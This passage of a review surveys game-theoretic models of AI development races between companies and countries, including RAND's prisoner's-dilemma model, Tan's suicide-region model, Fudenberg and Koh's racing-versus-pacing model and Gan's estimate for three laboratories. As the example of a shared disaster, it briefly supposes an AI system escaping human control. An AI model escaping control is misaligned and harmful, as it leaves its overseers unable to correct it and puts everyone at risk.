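The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, participants who were further behind were more likely to play unsafe. This effect was significant in the full regression, which controlled for a participant's first move (p = 0.048), but not in the one that did not (p = 0.113). When the participant had just played unsafe and the rival safe, the estimated effect was the opposite. The experiment therefore gives only tentative support to the 2013 model's result that weak developers gamble when they know only their own capability.

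Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without competition. It does not test whether unsafe strategies spread by imitation either, because each person played only one race.

Fernández Domingos and Han compared the results with an evolutionary model that has a fourth strategy, which starts unsafe and then copies the rival. With strong imitation, the model predicts mostly unsafe play at 10% and 60% and mostly safe play at 90%, but people showed no such drop in unsafe play. The model comes closer to the data if imitation is weak and developers often change strategy at random, but matching three group averages this way is weak evidence for the model. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with seven language models. The models' average rates of unsafe play in the first five rounds ranged from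 17% to 83%, but most of them showed a much narrower range of behaviour than people did.

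## When a disaster would hit every competitor

In the evolutionary models, a setback harms only the developer that took the risk. A shared disaster, such as an AI system escaping human control, would harm every developer, whoever caused it. Whether fear of such a disaster is enough to restrain developers depends largely on what each expects the others to do if it slows down.

### One choice for two countries

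*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models the race as a single choice by each of two countries, which can develop AGI at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that neglects risk. The first to succeed receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. Countries that make the same choice have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If at least one accelerates, both lose an amount c because of the shared risk.

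If its rival stays at the baseline pace, a country that accelerates raises its chance of being first by 0.5 − x. The gain is therefore (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the cost is c.

- If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did.
- If c is larger than the gain, it is a coordination game. Restraint by both countries and acceleration by both are each a Nash equilibrium, and both countries prefer restraint.

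Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so that the gain from accelerating alone is 2.

| Choices | Payoffs if c = 1 | Payoffs if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates | 7 for that country, 3 for the other | 5 for that country, 1 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

A larger disaster makes restraint possible here but never guarantees it. Once one country accelerates, both bear the full cost c, so the other may as well accelerate too. This assumes that a second accelerating country adds no danger, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge could be wrong. If it added a cost of more than 2 in the example, a country would hold back even when its rival accelerated.

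In a repeated version of the game, AGI may arrive in any round, and until then the countries earn income from lesser AI systems. Each country can threaten to accelerate in every later round if the other accelerates once. This threat can sustain restraint even when a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, provided that mutual restraint earns more in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. If AGI is likely to arrive soon, there may be no later rounds in which to punish a country that accelerates. The threat also works only if countries can detect acceleration, so Abraham and colleagues emphasise verification.

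Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe consider unequal competitors in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). They find that a developer that is behind gambles on risky technology if it strongly minds losing and is close enough to the leader to have a real chance of winning. Otherwise it holds back unless it catches up. They also find that safety improvements can lose part of their benefit, or even raise the total risk, because developers that had avoided the riskiest technology may start using it once it becomes somewhat safer.

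### A race to deploy first

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a shared disaster has no effect once a race to deploy is under way. Each of two developers can deploy an AGI system at a cost I. The system works safely with probability π and is then worth V. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each developer D. The first to deploy is the leader, and the other, the follower, gets a share S of the value. Their expected payoffs are

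leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same for both, so it cancels when a developer compares leading with following. Leading is better once V is above

I / ((1 − 2S)π).

Suppose I = 10, π = 0.8, D = 200 and the follower gets nothing. Each developer then wants to deploy first if AGI is worth more than 12.5, but the leader expects a profit only if it is worth more than 62.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 62.5 the "suicide region". At a value of 50, for example, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower expects to lose 40. Raising D to 300 widens the region, because the leader's break-even value rises to 87.5 while the lower threshold stays at 12.5.

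A developer that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. If it thinks its own system has an 80% chance of working safely and its rival's has a 70% chance, letting the rival lead adds 20 to its expected loss from a disaster. That is twice the cost of deployment, so the developer would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing. Tan therefore expects a limited accident would do little to slow the race unless it led to new rules, and could even speed it up.

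Tan's two remedies work by changing the difference between the leader's payoff and the follower's. Under the first, private liability, only the leader risks losing a deposit. If the leader loses it only in a disaster, a deposit of 2D makes the leader wait until deployment benefits the two developers jointly. In the example, that deposit is 400, and it raises the trigger to 112.5.

No developer could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and after one, nobody might be left to collect the money. Tan therefore suggests taking the deposit from any developer that deploys without independent safety certification, whether or not a disaster follows. The formula does not fit this version, because an uncertified developer would be certain to lose its deposit. A deposit of 80 would then have the same effect as one of 400, which makes the proposal somewhat more practical than it appears from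 Tan's calculation.

The second remedy is prize-sharing, which raises S. In the example, the trigger reaches 112.5 if the follower gets about 44% of the value, and the required share approaches half as D grows. If the money went to good causes that neither developer valued instead of to the rival, the leader would have to give away about 89% to have the same effect.

The cancellation depends on what would happen if a developer held back. Tan compares leading with losing to a rival that deploys an equally risky system at the same moment, so holding back does not lower the risk. But the model assumes that safety improves with time. Suppose AGI is worth 50 and both developers could wait until the chance of success rose from 80% to 90%, after which each would be equally likely to lead. Each would then expect to lose 2.5 by waiting, compared with 10 by leading immediately. With D at 300, the advantage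 of waiting grows from 7.5 to 17.5, so a larger disaster does encourage restraint if each developer expects the other to wait.

### Racing, pacing and the advance of safety

Fudenberg and Koh include the rival's response in their model. At every moment, each of two developers chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A developer's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the frontier is the higher of the two capabilities. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparedness, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the developers do.

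A disaster cannot happen while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, one may strike at any time and permanently end both developers' profits. The hazard rate, h, is the chance of a disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Pacing, or holding capability growth back so that safety can keep up, here means keeping the frontier at the threshold.

A developer's profits grow at a rate α when it races, and shrink at a smaller rate β when its rival races. Developers discount future profits at a rate r. Suppose two level developers start at the threshold, and the hazard rate is the same everywhere above it. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, while discounting and danger reduce the value of future profits at r + h. For each unit of current profit, racing is worth

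1 / (r + h − (α − β)).

If both pace, profits grow more slowly but there is no danger, so pacing is worth

1 / (r − g(α − β)).

Joint pacing therefore pays more than joint racing when

h > (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth that each developer gets when both race.

Racing stops being an equilibrium only at a higher hazard rate. If the rival will race regardless, a developer that slows to the threshold's speed loses (1 − g)α of growth, and its rival does nothing to make up for it. Slowing also reduces the danger only if the developer is ahead, because otherwise the rival sets the frontier. A leader gains by slowing against such a rival when

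h > (1 − g)α.

Take α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, for which the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Hazard rate | Which behaviour is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 1 | Only pacing |

Below 0.5, the developers are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because they earn more if both race than if both pace. Even an enforceable agreement would not lead them to pace. The public may still be worse off, since the payoffs count only the developers' profits. Above 1, racing fails Fudenberg and Koh's requirement that a strategy be the best choice from every position, including those in which one developer is ahead.

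Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each competitor expects the other to do, as in RAND's coordination game. At a hazard rate of 0.9, the payoff is 0.345 if both race and 0.4 if both pace. Suppose a leader at the threshold has a lead of 0.1 and slows down until its rival catches up. It gets about 0.37 if the rival then paces too, but 0.34 if the rival keeps racing, which is less than the 0.345 it would get by racing immediately.

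In the full model, the hazard rate can increase as the frontier moves further above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh apply the same cutoffs to an effective hazard rate, which is the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the actual rate. Pacing also has to begin early enough, because if the frontier is already far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up means a long period of danger without growth, and both developers prefer to race.

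Faster safety progress favours pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because racing then brings little extra growth. This progress raises the threshold, so developers can go further without danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that safer technology can invite more risk, but it concerns a different kind of progress. Safety work that only lowered the hazard rate above the threshold would favour racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model too.

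Hidden capabilities weaken restraint because they delay the rival's response. In an extension of the model, a new system becomes visible, earns profits and creates risk only after a fixed delay. A developer that races secretly can therefore build a lead before its rival reacts, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races. With the values above and a constant hazard rate of 0.9, the threat of a race sustains pacing only if the delay is at most about 0.61 units of time. At a hazard rate of 0.6, the limit is about 0.09. Once the hazard rate reaches the upper cutoff, pacing is sustainable with any delay.

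Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay by placing staff from outside organisations that test AI systems, such as METR, inside companies. Their extension may understate the value of this because they assume a system is harmless until its developer deploys it.

This model differs from Tan's in its assumption about whether a developer can lower the risk it faces by pausing. In Tan's race it cannot, because the rival deploys anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader's pause lowers the risk directly, and when two developers are level, a pause by one lowers it if the other follows. If the other keeps racing, the pause achieves nothing, as in Tan's model. The case for restraint is therefore strongest when developers can see each other slow down and have time to respond before anyone deploys a dangerous system.

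### How much difference would a common rule make?

Gan estimates the gap between racing and following a common rule when there are three laboratories. In the model, the race starts at AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends at AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A disaster at any laboratory destroys the value of all three. The laboratories also compete for a prize worth half the industry's value, and a laboratory that arrives earlier is more likely to win it.

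The figures for racing are inputs to the model. Gan takes a duration of 18 months and a 75% risk of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and assumes that racing laboratories put 50% of their computing power into capability research. Gan then sets the importance of speed in the contest so that the laboratories choose that share. The model calculates the other rows of the table from these inputs.

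| Conditions | Share of computing power for capability research | Duration | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each laboratory counts all the harm its research may cause the industry | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The common rule sets the research share that maximises the laboratories' joint payoff, without counting customers or other outsiders. That share is 0.06%, which almost stops capability research. If the rule could delay the outcome by at most 12 months, the best version would take 30 months and leave a risk of 47%. If only one laboratory adopted the 0.06% share, its rivals would cut theirs only to 35%, and the risk would be 57%.

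Two forces make laboratories race faster than the common rule would allow. Each laboratory counts only its own loss from a disaster, which is a third of the industry's loss, and each can improve its odds of the prize by arriving earlier. If Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If laboratories first start counting the whole industry's losses, removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the gap, so the average across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. When a laboratory ignores two-thirds of the harm, any gain from speed, including better odds of the prize, becomes three times as large relative to the harm it counts.

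The contest's share also depends on the assumed danger. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when removed first and 20% when removed second, an average of 44%. If the risk is below about 12%, the model can explain without a contest why laboratories put half their computing power into capability research. The claim that the prize is the main cause of racing is therefore convincing only if the danger is high.

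Open publication could replace the common rule in an ideal case. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each laboratory's research would also advance all three equally, so each would weigh the full danger of going faster against the full benefit and slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Gan notes that real releases come late, laboratories keep some research private, and publications reach foreign rivals. The model also leaves out misuse, although publication could help people who want to cause harm.

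Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to have internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, includes no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from going faster as it did before.

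The accord could still lower the risk by increasing safety work. If every laboratory raised the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk in a race would fall from 75% to 54%. Laboratories would offset part of the benefit by raising their capability research from 50% to 75% in response. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the risk would be 4.1%.

Gan argues that even a voluntary pledge on speed would fail, because each laboratory would gain by breaking it. This conclusion depends on laboratories choosing their research shares only once, so they cannot respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of renewed racing can keep laboratories to such a pledge if rivals discover a breach soon enough. The accord's audits could help rivals discover one in time, but the accord does not require companies to publish the results.
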